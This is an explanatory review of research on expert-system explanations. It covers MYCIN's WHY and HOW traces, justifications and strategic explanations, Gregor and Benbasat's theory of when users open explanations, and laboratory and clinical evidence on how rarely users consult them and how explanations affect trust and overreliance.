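# Did users consult and trust the explanations of expert systems?

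## How expert systems explained themselves, and why users were expected to care

An expert system, or knowledge-based system, is a computer program that gives advice by applying rules or other knowledge taken from human experts. Researchers and companies built such programs from the 1970s to the 1990s for tasks like medical diagnosis and financial analysis. Many had an explanation facility, which shows how the program reached its advice or why it needs a piece of information. Builders expected explanations to help users decide whether to accept the advice. Lacave and Díez (2004) wrote in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that without explanations, users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would hesitate to accept a right one. Experiments on whether users behaved this way are hard to interpret without knowing which kind of explanation the users saw, because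 the term covered several quite different kinds of text.

### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

Discussions of how expert systems explained themselves usually start with MYCIN, a program that a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on identifying infections and choosing antibiotics. Most of its medical judgement consisted of if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives a short example: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test that sorts bacteria into two groups) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true.

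MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it worked back from a goal to the facts it needed. To identify an organism, for example, it collected every rule that draws a conclusion about identity and tried them in turn. Each condition whose truth was still unknown became a new goal, with rules of its own. When no rule could settle a condition, the program asked the physician. The program therefore controlled the conversation, and the physician had to answer a long series of questions whose purpose was not always apparent.

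In an example from Scott and colleagues, the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program first prints its interpretation of that request (why does it matter whether the infection began in hospital?). It then prints the rule it is trying to apply, Rule 037, separating the conditions already settled from those still open. The settled conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped, and can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did *not* acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A "no" from the physician would therefore complete the conditions, and the rule would fire, meaning that the program would record its conclusion.

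Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain. The program needs the family to find the organism's identity, and it prints Rule 003, which connects the two. Typing HOW moves down the chain. If the physician types HOW about the line on oxygen, the program shows that Rule 027 fired earlier, giving 0.8 for an organism that tolerates conditions with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that grows only without it. If the physician asks HOW the program established the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered.

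All of this relied on the history tree, a record the program kept as it ran of each goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each succeeded or failed. After the consultation, a separate module could search this record to answer typed questions, including negative ones, such as why the program had ruled out streptococcus. An account of the steps or rules a system used in a particular case is called a trace explanation. According to *Explanation as a primary task in problem solving*, the why and how commands became the foundation of nearly all later explanation facilities.

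*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, traces the explanation facility to RULE, a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe added so that programmers could see the LISP code of the rule under consideration. The group then noticed that showing the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's question to a physician. Randall Davis renamed the command WHY and added the history tree and HOW. The origin matters somewhat because what helps a programmer find a faulty rule does not necessarily help a physician judge a recommendation. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, concluded that edited traces helped with debugging but were of limited value to most users.

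The strength of traces was their accuracy. The obvious alternative was canned text, which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the program. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, points out that a programmer can change the code without updating the canned text, so that the explanation no longer matches what the program does. An explanation generated from the code itself cannot become outdated in this way. A MYCIN trace correctly reported what the program had done, and the complaints against it were not about accuracy.

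### What a true trace leaves out

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) made one of MYCIN's rules well known: if the patient is under eight years old, do not prescribe tetracycline. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but nobody had put that reason into the program. A trace can therefore show that the rule fired, but not why the rule exists. MYCIN could still give correct advice, just as, in Swartout's comparison, a cook can follow a recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for.

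The omission is harmless as long as the rule fits the patient. But Clancey argues that a user must know the basis of a rule to know when to break it. A child with a dangerous infection may need tetracycline, because the infection might kill and the drug will not. A physician who sees only the rule against the drug cannot weigh the risk of stained teeth against the risk of death. The trace therefore leaves out the information a user would need to catch an error in such a case.

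Clancey discovered what MYCIN's explanations lacked when he tried to teach medical students from its rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. The explanations helped students surprisingly little, because they left out both the reasons for the rules and the plan behind them. One rule about meningitis has as its first condition that the infection is meningitis, and as its third that the infection is bacterial. The rule's writer was following a sensible strategy, from the general disease to the particular kind, but the program recorded only the order. Elsewhere the order reflected no strategy. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids merely because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. A physician reading the trace could not have told the meaningful sequence from the accidental one.

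Explanations could also be cluttered with record-keeping. Swartout worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. Its trace of a thyroid function check listed steps such as adding a condition to the "reasons of reduction" at the same level as the medical steps. Swartout thought this was more likely to confuse a physician than to enlighten one.

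In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Digitalis Advisor and ask questions aloud as they occurred to them. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, others wanted a justification (why make a temporary reduction in the dose?), and others were unsure what a term on the screen meant. The program's own explanation routines could handle only the questions about method. The evidence is thin, because Swartout made no formal analysis and gives no counts. The participants were also putting their questions to a person in the room, who answered them, and this is much easier than querying a program. Still, it is an early record of people asking for explanations that a trace could not supply.

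Swartout's remedy was to have a system, XPLAIN, write the advice program and record the reasons for its code. XPLAIN started from a model of the causal facts about digitalis and a set of general principles of treatment. One principle was, roughly, that if a finding in the patient can cause a dangerous change that too much of the drug also causes, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present. XPLAIN matched this principle against the causal facts, found that low potassium and high calcium both fit, wrote the code for each check, and stored the link between the code and the principle. When a physician asked the old program why it wanted a calcium level, it replied that the top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. With XPLAIN, a physician who asks why the program wants a potassium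 level reads that low potassium makes the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, that digitalis does the same, and that the program therefore lowers the dose when potassium is low. This second reply gives a justification, which is the domain knowledge or causal reason that supports a rule or conclusion.

MYCIN's explanations left out its overall plan for solving the problem, so Clancey and colleagues rebuilt it as NEOMYCIN, which kept the rules for diagnostic strategy separate from the medical facts. NEOMYCIN could then give strategic explanations, which describe that plan. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) give an example in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*. When the physician asks why it matters whether the patient has recently been in hospital, the program replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking generally into the patient's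 medical history, and that some general questions remain unasked.

Neither remedy produces a single definitive explanation of a piece of advice. A causal explanation has no natural stopping point, as Clancey observes, and explaining the tetracycline rule quickly leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Somebody has to choose where to stop, and the choice depends on what the reader knows and wants. Physicians asked to justify rules they believed and followed very often could not, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. A satisfying reason can also be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose", an account that biologists have since discredited but that still works as a memory aid.

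### Sorting the explanations

By 1991 these lines of work had converged on a standard way of classifying explanations by their content. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, illustrates it with an imaginary system that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine.

| Kind of explanation | What the user learns | The clogged filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The steps taken in this case | The user reported a spluttering engine, and a rule links that symptom to the filter |
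| Strategic | The plan behind the steps | Of three engine subsystems, the program checked fuel first because the symptoms pointed there |
| Deep | The knowledge that makes the conclusion reasonable | A clogged filter keeps petrol from the carburettor, so the engine fails |

Southwick's "deep" category includes justifications like those XPLAIN produced. Other researchers use "deep" more broadly, for any general domain knowledge behind a concept or conclusion, as opposed to the steps the system took in a particular case.

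Systems can provide the same explanation in different ways. In MYCIN, the physician had to interrupt the consultation and type a command. A system can also display explanations automatically or put them behind a hypertext link that takes one click. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a later review of the experiments, Gregor and Benbasat argue that these methods differ in the effort they require, and that people will not use explanations that take too much effort to get.

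Explanations also differ in when they appear. A feedforward explanation is general and comes before the advice, while the user is still entering data. For example, an analyst might be shown what a financial ratio measures and why the system needs it. A feedback explanation comes after the advice and concerns a particular conclusion. MYCIN's WHY fits neither label well, because it came before the advice but dealt with the patient at hand.

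The meaning of "Why" changed between the systems and the experiments. In MYCIN, a physician typed WHY to learn the reason for a *question* the system had asked. Clancey translates this as asking in what rule the current goal appears and what that rule concludes about, so the reply was part of the reasoning trace. In the scheme that Jasbir Dhaliwal and colleagues drew up for later experiments, as Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) summarise it, a Why explanation justifies a *conclusion* by giving the reason it holds or matters, and the trace goes under How. An experiment in which users mostly chose Why is therefore not evidence that they wanted what MYCIN printed. If anything, it suggests that they wanted justifications, which MYCIN lacked.

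### The demand for explanations

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five reasons for making expert systems explain themselves: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Acceptance and persuasion are hard to reconcile with the hope that users would catch mistakes, because an explanation can persuade users even when the advice is unsound. Southwick warned that some explanations may leave a user content with a conclusion but no better able to refute it, and judged an explanation by whether the user could act on the conclusion or refute it.

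The MYCIN group had little evidence on whether explanations would win physicians over. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another of its retrospectives, acknowledges that the group was convinced explanation was crucial to acceptance but relied on intuition, because it could not prove this without controlled studies in a working clinic. It never had the chance to run them, since no clinic ever used MYCIN routinely. A consultation could take half an hour to an hour, and most physicians seemed quite satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics.

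In 1980 the group asked physicians what they wanted. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, drew on two samples. The first was 85 physicians, nine in ten of those registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing. The second was 61 physicians who returned the questionnaire, 41% of the 149 picked at random, by specialty, from Stanford's clinical faculty and affiliated doctors nearby. Of the 146 physicians in the two samples, 46% had no experience with computers. Among other things, the physicians rated fifteen statements about what a consultation system should be able to do, from strong disagreement (-2) to strong agreement (+2).

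The statement that systems should be able to explain their diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, with a mean of 1.42. Portability and ready access followed at 1.14. The statements that a system should never err in planning treatment (-0.25) and should never make an incorrect diagnosis (-0.45) ranked near the bottom. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

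These figures do not show whether physicians cared more for explanation than for accuracy. The low-scoring statements demand a system that is *never* wrong, and a physician could think this unreasonable, as one would of a human colleague, and still care a great deal how often the system is right. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since most respondents had signed up to hear about medical computing and nearly all worked at or near Stanford. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, though elsewhere in the paper they see no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly.

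The main difficulty is that the survey measured opinions about a capability, which a larger and better sample would not have changed. Physicians could agree that a system should be *able* to explain itself without expecting to ask it to, just as people want the terms of a contract to be available and sign without reading them. They also rated each statement separately and without giving anything up, whereas a physician at a terminal spends time on every WHY while a patient waits. The ratings do not show how often physicians would have spent that time, or whether what they read would have led them to overrule bad advice.

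The MYCIN group nonetheless took the survey as confirming its early intuition, and the assumption persisted after MYCIN. Dhaliwal remarked in a 1993 thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, that since MYCIN everyone had taken it for granted that such systems must explain themselves, and that this belief had prompted much work on generating explanations without theory or evidence to support it.

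## Gregor and Benbasat's account of when explanations are used and what they do

In a 1999 paper in *MIS Quarterly*, a leading information-systems journal, the researchers Shirley Gregor and Izak Benbasat tried to supply the missing theory. They gathered the experiments on explanations, most of them run with knowledge-based systems, and connected the results to three existing theories. Two of these, on cognitive effort and on learning, mainly concern when a person opens an explanation. The third, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, concerns how the explanation affects the person's beliefs.

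They also complained that people building newer intelligent systems, and even word-processor help functions, often neglected what earlier researchers had learned. Haynes (2000) noticed the shortage of theory too, remarking in *Explanations of Information Systems* that until recently little research in the field had addressed what it means to explain something. *Theorizing Explanations* (2026), a review of 44 information-systems studies of explainable AI, starts from the same lack of theoretical grounding.

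### Why anyone opens an explanation

On the cognitive-effort view, people economise on mental work, so they open an explanation only if they expect the benefit to exceed the trouble. A simple inequality captures the idea. A user opens the explanation if

*p* × *g* > *c*

where *p* is the user's estimate of the chance that reading will change the decision, *g* is the gain from changing it, and *c* is the cost in time and attention. If *p* is close to zero, a very small cost is enough to keep the explanation closed. This fits a result from Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, that even a single keystroke may affect whether a user views an explanation.

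But the user has to estimate *p* before reading the explanation. Someone who sees nothing odd in the advice will expect to learn nothing from the explanation and won't open it, even when it would have exposed a mistake. Gregor and Benbasat name three occasions on which explanations matter to users, and one is when the user perceives an anomaly. For instance, a loan officer who thinks a firm is healthy may be surprised when the system rates it as weak. A plausible error is unlikely to seem anomalous, so the theory gives no reason to expect users to check the explanation.

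In an early study, Dhaliwal found that users opened the fewest explanations when they agreed with the system either very much or very little, which complicates this account. The effort view predicts low use under strong agreement, but at first sight it does not predict low use under strong disagreement, which should be the largest anomaly. Perhaps users who strongly disagreed had already dismissed the system and expected nothing it displayed to change their minds, in which case *p* would again be small.

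Users also consult explanations when they want to learn. Researchers studying this have relied mostly on the psychologist John Anderson's theory of how people acquire skills, which separates declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) from procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, describe how a learner first stores facts about the task and works through them with conscious effort, then compiles them into procedures with practice, and eventually performs almost automatically. A trainee loan officer may know how to define a financial ratio but be unable to spot trouble in a balance sheet. A senior officer spots it without deliberate thought, and so has less use for an explanation of the basics.

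A user who entirely agrees with the advice may still open an explanation to learn something for later cases. This makes counts of opened explanations harder to interpret, because they include both users who are checking the system and users who are learning from it, and only checking has much to do with catching errors.

Finally, users consult explanations when they need a specific piece of knowledge to take part properly in solving the problem. Gregor's 2001 field study, *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, found that users consulted explanations more when they had to contribute to the solution themselves. It relates this to the "production paradox" known from online help systems, in which people busy with a task are reluctant to stop and learn, even when learning would speed it up. They will stop if they cannot continue without the information.

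### A loan recommendation in Toulmin's terms

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin described how people defend claims in practical fields such as law, where strict logical proof is rarely possible. He divided an argument into six parts. The *claim* is the conclusion, and the *data* are the facts offered to support it. The *warrant* is the general statement that permits the step from data to claim, and the *backing* is the knowledge that supports the warrant. The *qualifier* indicates how strong the claim is, and the *rebuttal* is the set of circumstances in which the claim would fail.

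In Nah and Benbasat's experiment, participants played corporate loan officers and judged a loan application from Canacom, an imaginary company, with five years of its financial statements to consult. Among other things, they rated the firm's liquidity, meaning its ability to pay its bills as they fall due. They had help from FINALYZER, a simulated knowledge-based system that the researchers based on the reasoning of six senior financial analysts. Suppose such a system judges a firm's liquidity to be weak. With invented figures, the argument might run as follows.

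| Part | The loan example | Where the user would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The firm's liquidity is weak | The advice itself |
| Data | It has $0.9 million in current assets and $1.2 million in debts due within a year, a ratio of 0.75 | Trace |
| Warrant | A firm with a ratio below 1 will have trouble paying its bills | Trace, if it prints the rule |
| Qualifier | Probably (0.8) | Trace, if the rule has a certainty factor |
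| Backing | The firm must pay these debts from cash, or from assets it can soon turn into cash | Justification |
| Rebuttal | Unless customers pay the firm well before it has to pay its suppliers, as in many supermarkets | Neither, unless the builder adds it |

A loan officer who reads only the trace can check that the system took the right figures from the balance sheet and divided them correctly, but cannot judge whether the rule suits this firm. The justification shows that the rule depends on the timing of cash, and knowing that, the officer might well think of the supermarket without help. MYCIN's tetracycline rule likewise did not include its justification.

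Strategic explanations fit Toulmin's model poorly. Telling a user that the system examined liquidity before long-term solvency may help them follow the analysis, but it doesn't support the claim that liquidity is weak. If persuasion works as the model implies, justifications should change minds more than traces or strategic explanations do. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, a 1995 experiment with twenty practising auditors, found that they did.

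Haynes suggests that laws and law-like statements, including accounting standards and regulations, can serve as backing, so backing need not be causal. For example, a loan officer may accept a ratio test because the bank's regulator requires it, without having any view about cash flow. Such backing can make the claim more convincing without helping the officer see when the test misleads.

### The design advice and its tensions

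Gregor and Benbasat advise builders to display explanations automatically when this won't get in the user's way, and otherwise to put them behind hypertext links. They also want explanations to be specific to the case, not generic. The advice on access follows from the effort view, since both methods reduce *c*. Mao found in *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995) that easier access through hypertext led both novices and experts to request deep explanations more often.

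Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, take from the 1999 review the further recommendations that explanations should match the user's level of knowledge and that systems should offer both feedforward and feedback explanations. The second recommendation is in tension with the preference for specific explanations, because feedforward explanations are general by nature. A builder could reduce this tension by linking general knowledge to the point in the case where the user needs it. In Mao's hypertext group, users requested about 37% of the deep explanations while making a judgement about the case, and the rest in the abstract.

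Displaying explanations automatically saves users the effort of opening them, but users still have to read them. Arnold and colleagues cite Gregor and Benbasat among those who warn that too much information can overload the user. Researchers also can't use click logs to tell whether users consulted an explanation that was displayed automatically.

Arnold and colleagues compared automatic with voluntary explanations in three-day training sessions for accountants with one to three years of insolvency experience. Participants worked through re-enacted cases with the INSOLVE system. In the automatic condition, the system showed definitions at first, then rule traces, and strategic explanations on the last day. In the voluntary condition, users had to select explanations themselves. The 67 people who finished also arranged 25 concepts on a screen before and after the training, and the researchers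 measured how closely each arrangement resembled that of experts. Automatic explanations brought the arrangements significantly closer to the experts'.

This supports the recommendation but does not isolate the effect of automatic display. The automatic version also chose the order of the explanations, so the benefit may have come from good sequencing. The researchers also could not assign people at random, because each session used one version and firms sent staff to whichever session suited them. Finally, they measured how participants organised their knowledge, not whether they would have noticed bad advice.

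### Causes and effects of use

Benbasat had already worked on the problem with Jasbir Dhaliwal in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* (1996), which started from learning theory and set out a two-part framework for experiments. The first part covers what might cause people to seek explanations, including the user's expertise, the types of explanation on offer, and how far the user agrees with the system. The second covers what explanations might affect: explanation use behaviour, learning, perceptions, and judgemental decision making.

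Dhaliwal and Benbasat's framework mostly lists things to vary and measure, whereas the 1999 review offers mechanisms that predict the results. Dhaliwal and Benbasat treat users' agreement with the system as a cause of explanation use, while Gregor and Benbasat treat it as a result, and both may be right. If users who read more explanations also agree more with the system, the correlation alone cannot show whether reading persuaded them or whether they read more because they were already inclined to agree. To find out, an experimenter has to randomly assign who gets explanations.

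The framework's separation of perceptions from decisions also proved useful. In Dhaliwal's thesis, greater use of feedback explanations improved the accuracy of users' judgements but not how useful they thought the explanations were. Greater use of feedforward explanations improved perceived usefulness but not accuracy. A researcher who had measured only perceptions would therefore have preferred feedforward explanations.

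### Deserved and undeserved trust

Gregor and Benbasat expect explanations that follow Toulmin's model to be more persuasive and to bring "greater trust, agreement, satisfaction, and acceptance". This prediction does not depend on whether the advice is right. Toulmin's model describes the form of an argument, and a false backing can fit that form as well as a true one, as "bacteria eat glucose" did for generations of medical students. If the firm in the loan example were a supermarket, the system could present data, warrant, qualifier and backing in good order and still reach the wrong conclusion.

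One might reply that the review also credits well-designed explanations with improving performance, and that performance would surely suffer if users were accepting bad advice. But it need not. Take a yes-or-no decision in which the system is right with probability *r*, and users accept its advice with probability *a* whether or not it is right. They decide correctly when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice, so their accuracy is

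*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

which rises with *a* whenever *r* is above one half. Say the system is right 80% of the time, and explanations raise acceptance from 70% to 90% across the board. Accuracy rises from 62% to 74%. Over the same hundred cases, the number in which users follow wrong advice goes up from 14 to 18. Adherence (how closely users follow the advice) has increased, performance has improved, and so has overreliance, which is following advice that is wrong. The users have become no better at telling good advice from bad.

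The measures in some experiments make this hard to detect. Nah and Benbasat measure persuasion by "congruence", the similarity between users' ratings and those of the experts whose knowledge went into FINALYZER. They also judge accuracy against those experts' agreed ratings, and FINALYZER's analyses were in line with them. A user who accepted everything on the screen without thinking would have appeared both thoroughly persuaded and highly accurate. An experiment can separate deserved from undeserved trust only if the system is wrong in some cases.

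A better defence of the Toulmin approach is that a full argument gives the user a warrant to question, which a bare conclusion does not. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) hold that explanation should persuade only as a consequence of understanding, including an understanding of the mistakes a system can make. Such mistakes fit naturally in Toulmin's rebuttal. If a system displayed the rebuttal, users might agree with it less in some cases, but it might deserve more trust overall.

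This defence assumes that users examine the argument. Nah and Benbasat draw on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people can change their minds by two routes. On the central route they weigh the content of a message, and on the peripheral route they respond to cues such as the apparent expertise of its source. A novice might accept the liquidity rating after thinking about cash flow, or because the explanation sounds as if a senior analyst wrote it, and would enter the same number in either case. The 1995 auditing experiment was meant to apply to fields where nobody can readily verify a decision, and users in those fields may have little to judge by except the argument and its tone.

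Gregor and Benbasat add that acceptance may extend from the explanation to "the system as a whole". If so, their effort theory implies that a user who has come to trust the system will expect to gain less from the next explanation and be less inclined to open it. Even a sound explanation of correct advice could therefore make a later error easier to miss.

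## How often users opened explanations, and what made them do so

According to Gregor and Benbasat, people open an explanation when something in the advice surprises them, when they want to learn, or when they cannot finish the task without it. Otherwise they skip it to save effort. Researchers tested parts of this theory in laboratories, where participants worked on an invented case and asked for whatever explanations they wanted. There is far less evidence about people who use these systems at work.

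### Dhaliwal's experiment with FINALYZER

Dhaliwal had 80 novices and experts make financial judgements with FINALYZER, the simulated loan-analysis system that Nah and Benbasat later adapted. Nah and Benbasat report that the six analysts behind the system had 12 to 23 years of relevant experience. The researchers recorded the analysts thinking aloud about the loan case and turned their reasoning into smaller analyses of topics such as liquidity, capital structure and profitability. Two accounting professors, three doctoral students and two junior analysts tried the system, and none noticed that it was a simulation. Dhaliwal's participants rated the expertise it displayed very highly.

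A simulation lets an experimenter show everyone the same advice and explanations, so differences in what people open come from the people and the conditions. The drawback is that the participants used a polished system that gave sound advice, and no bank would lose money if they judged badly.

In the adapted version, users chose one of the smaller analyses and saw a list of the financial concepts involved, then the company's ratios, then the system's conclusions. They could ask for three types of explanation about a concept and three about a conclusion.

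| Type | About a concept | About a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why the concept is useful and important | Why the conclusion is relevant and important |
| How | The definition of the concept | How the system reached the conclusion |
| Strategic | How the concept relates to others in the task | How the conclusion relates to other conclusions and to the goal |

The two columns roughly match Dhaliwal's feedforward and feedback explanations, but the adapted version also let users open explanations of concepts from the screens that showed conclusions.

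Dhaliwal found that participants used feedback explanations significantly more than feedforward ones, as the effort account would predict. While users are looking at a list of ratios, the system has not yet drawn any conclusion they could doubt, and anyone with accounting training already knows, or believes they know, what the ratios mean. Once the system has concluded that liquidity is weak, users can compare that conclusion with their own opinion.

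They also used Why and How explanations significantly more than Strategic ones, perhaps because a plan gives little support to any particular conclusion and so is less useful to someone deciding whether to accept one. But an explanation's position in the interface can produce the same pattern. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 people received hints from a tutoring system and could open pages explaining them. They opened the "why" pages more than the "how" pages, but they also opened pages less often the further along the navigation path the pages were. To find out which type people prefer, an experimenter would therefore have to vary the order of the options.

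Expertise made no significant difference to the proportion of explanations people used, though it did affect which types they chose. This is somewhat surprising because, under Anderson's theory of skill, experts work almost automatically and should need less help. Perhaps novices opened explanations to learn about as often as experts opened them to check. It is also possible that experts opened somewhat fewer and that an experiment with 80 people was too small to detect the difference.

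Participants opened feedback explanations more often than feedforward ones. Using feedback explanations was associated with more accurate judgements, and Dhaliwal found this benefit for the Why type in particular. Only the use of feedforward explanations was associated with higher ratings of usefulness. There was also evidence that both novices and experts benefited from using the system.

These results do not establish that reading explanations caused the improvement, because participants chose how much to open. Careful people may have opened more explanations, and may also have judged the company better even without them.

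### Why strong disagreement did not lead to more requests

Dhaliwal found that users consulted explanations least when they agreed or disagreed most strongly with the system, and most when they were in between. Of Dhaliwal's results, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because if disagreement prompts requests, those who disagreed most should have asked most.

The effort account can accommodate this, provided that the chance of changing one's mind depends on two things. The explanation must contain something at odds with the user's view, and the user must be willing to give way to it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that disagreement *d* runs from 0 to 1, that the first chance equals *d*, and that the second equals 1 − *d*. The chance that reading will change the decision is then

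*p* = *d*(1 − *d*)

which is 0.09 when *d* is 0.1, rises to 0.25 when *d* is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when *d* is 0.9. If an explanation is worth opening only when *p* exceeds 0.15, users with *d* between about 0.18 and 0.82 will open it and the rest will not. Those at the top end have plenty to disagree about, but they have already dismissed the system and leave its explanation unread.

Other research makes such dismissal believable. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, describe two earlier experiments in which students kept ignoring good advice from a decision support system (a program that helps people make decisions, often from a statistical model). The students did so even when they could see that the system was outperforming them and the experimenters were paying for performance. Someone who ignores a system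 they can see is doing better is unlikely to be curious about its reasons. Nah and Benbasat add a motive that applies especially to experts, who they argue have a personal stake in their judgements and tend to use their knowledge to defend them. They base this argument on a theory of how people respond to views that conflict with their own.

Still, some people who disagree with a conclusion do engage with it. One of Nah and Benbasat's experts called it dangerous to conclude, as FINALYZER's output did, that the company was accepting lower asset turnover (sales relative to assets) in return for a higher profit margin. The expert said the higher margin might come from a better computer and the lower turnover from bad management. This is close to ideal checking, since the expert accepted the facts and challenged the inference. But the expert was working in a group of three, with an assistant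 operating the system at the group's request, and people may argue more readily in front of colleagues than alone at a screen.

The inverted U can also be explained without assuming dismissal. If participants reported their agreement after seeing the explanations, reading them may have changed it. Suppose many participants strongly disagreed at first, and those who read the explanations moved towards the system's view. Those who still strongly disagreed would then mostly be people who had not read the explanations, so use would appear low among them even though disagreement had prompted many requests. There may also have been few participants who strongly disagreed, given how highly participants rated FINALYZER's expertise.

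This pattern is bad for catching mistakes, whatever its cause. An explanation could prevent an error by giving users a reason to change their minds when they strongly agree with wrong advice or strongly disagree with right advice, but the inverted U implies that these users probably won't open it. Explanations that people must ask for would then mainly reach undecided users.

### What one keystroke changed

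One way to get more users to read explanations might be to show them automatically. Gönül and colleagues distinguish explanations that users request, those that are always displayed, and "intelligent" ones that appear when the system determines that the user needs them. Everett compared the first two types in a study of 260 students, who used a simulated expert system to match products to manufacturing processes. Some students had to press a key to see an explanation, while others saw it automatically. Everett's single-keystroke result comes from comparing these two groups.

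Many users probably worked with what was on the screen without considering whether an explanation was worth opening. Pressing a key takes a fraction of a second, much less time than reading the explanation. If users had been weighing the effort against the benefit, the keystroke could have deterred only those who already thought the explanation barely worth reading. An optional explanation may also look unimportant because the designer has treated it as unnecessary.

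Whether users press the key to open an explanation may also affect what they think of the system. Everett found that students rated the system higher on many measures when it included justifications, even on some that justifications should not have affected, such as ease of use. A student who never presses the key may therefore judge a system with good justifications as though it had none.

Mao's experiment gives more direct evidence on access, because computer logs recorded each request. Each of the 26 professionals and 29 accounting students used one of two versions of a financial analysis system. Both versions contained the same information, but one offered explanations through hypertext and the other through conventional text. Professionals and students both requested deep explanations more often with the hypertext version, so the effect of easy access is not confined to students with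 little interest in the task.

A click log records much the same thing whether a user glances at an explanation or studies it. *Toward Personalized XAI* used an eye-tracker to measure how long participants looked at the explanations they had opened. The average was 38.5 seconds per hint received, but individual figures ranged from under a second to 140 seconds.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants recorded their own more or less instinctive choice before they could see an AI system's suggestion, and they often did not read the explanations in detail. The researchers say they do something similar when they use language models, often noticing that an answer has a source without paying much attention to its contents.

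### When users had to do part of the work

In *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, Gregor changed the task instead of the display. The 41 participants used a personal financial planning system that, unlike FINALYZER, was a real operational product. They could first explore the explanations during guided problem solving. They then worked on problems, some of which required cooperation, meaning that both the person and the system had to contribute to the procedures, constraints and strategies for solving them.

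The cooperative problems led participants to use explanations more, as the effort account predicts, and the effect was stronger among those who had explored the explanations more fully during the guided stage. These participants may have learned where to find what they needed, which would make looking take less effort, or they may have been more curious to begin with. The difference matters to employers, who can train staff to use explanations more easily than they can make them curious.

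People who used explanations more often also solved the problems better, and there was some evidence that this link was stronger on the cooperative problems. As in Dhaliwal's experiment, participants chose whether to use explanations, so ability or diligence could explain some of the link.

Gregor's result suggests that people who oversee an expert system in the usual way have little reason to read its explanations. Their only task is to approve or reject a finished recommendation, which they can do without understanding it. If they had to supply a missing constraint or choose the next step, they would get stuck without that understanding. An organisation that wants its staff to consult explanations may therefore do better to involve them in solving the problem than to add an explanation button. This takes more of their time, though, and organisations often buy such systems to save time.

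### People at work

These experiments are better evidence of what raises or lowers the use of explanations than of how often people would open them in ordinary work. Laboratory participants have set aside an hour or so for the task, nobody is waiting for their answer, and skipping the explanations doesn't help them finish a day's work sooner. They may also know the explanation facility unusually well. Nah and Benbasat, for example, trained their groups on the system's features with a practice case before they began. These conditions probably make use higher in the laboratory than at work. Gregor's study comes closer to practice because it used an operational system, but its participants were still in an experiment, working on the kind of problems the researcher had chosen.

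There are very few counts of how often people opened an expert system's explanations during routine work. The closest evidence comes from decision support in general practice, where programs apply rules from medical guidelines to patients' records and alert the physician. In several of these systems, the physician has to click to read the advice. Their logs therefore measure how often physicians opened the advice, which people usually do before asking for the reasons behind it.

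*Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* reports that, over nine months, general practitioners clicked on 188 of the system's 3,848 notifications (5%) to open the information and advice. They responded to 76, dismissing 44 and saying they would follow the advice in the other 32. Clicking was most frequent in the first month and declined steadily after that. Overload from this system can hardly be the reason, because the average practitioner received fewer than one notification every two working days. Practitioners also varied widely, from some who never clicked to others who opened nearly everything.

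Dutch practices opened even fewer alerts from a system called NHGDoc. Server data in *Exposure to and experiences with a computerized decision support intervention* show that they opened 0.24% of alerts about patients with heart failure and 0.35% of alerts overall. Yet in a questionnaire, 38% of the general practitioners said they used the system sometimes, and another 10% said often or always. Some may have counted seeing an alert as using the system.

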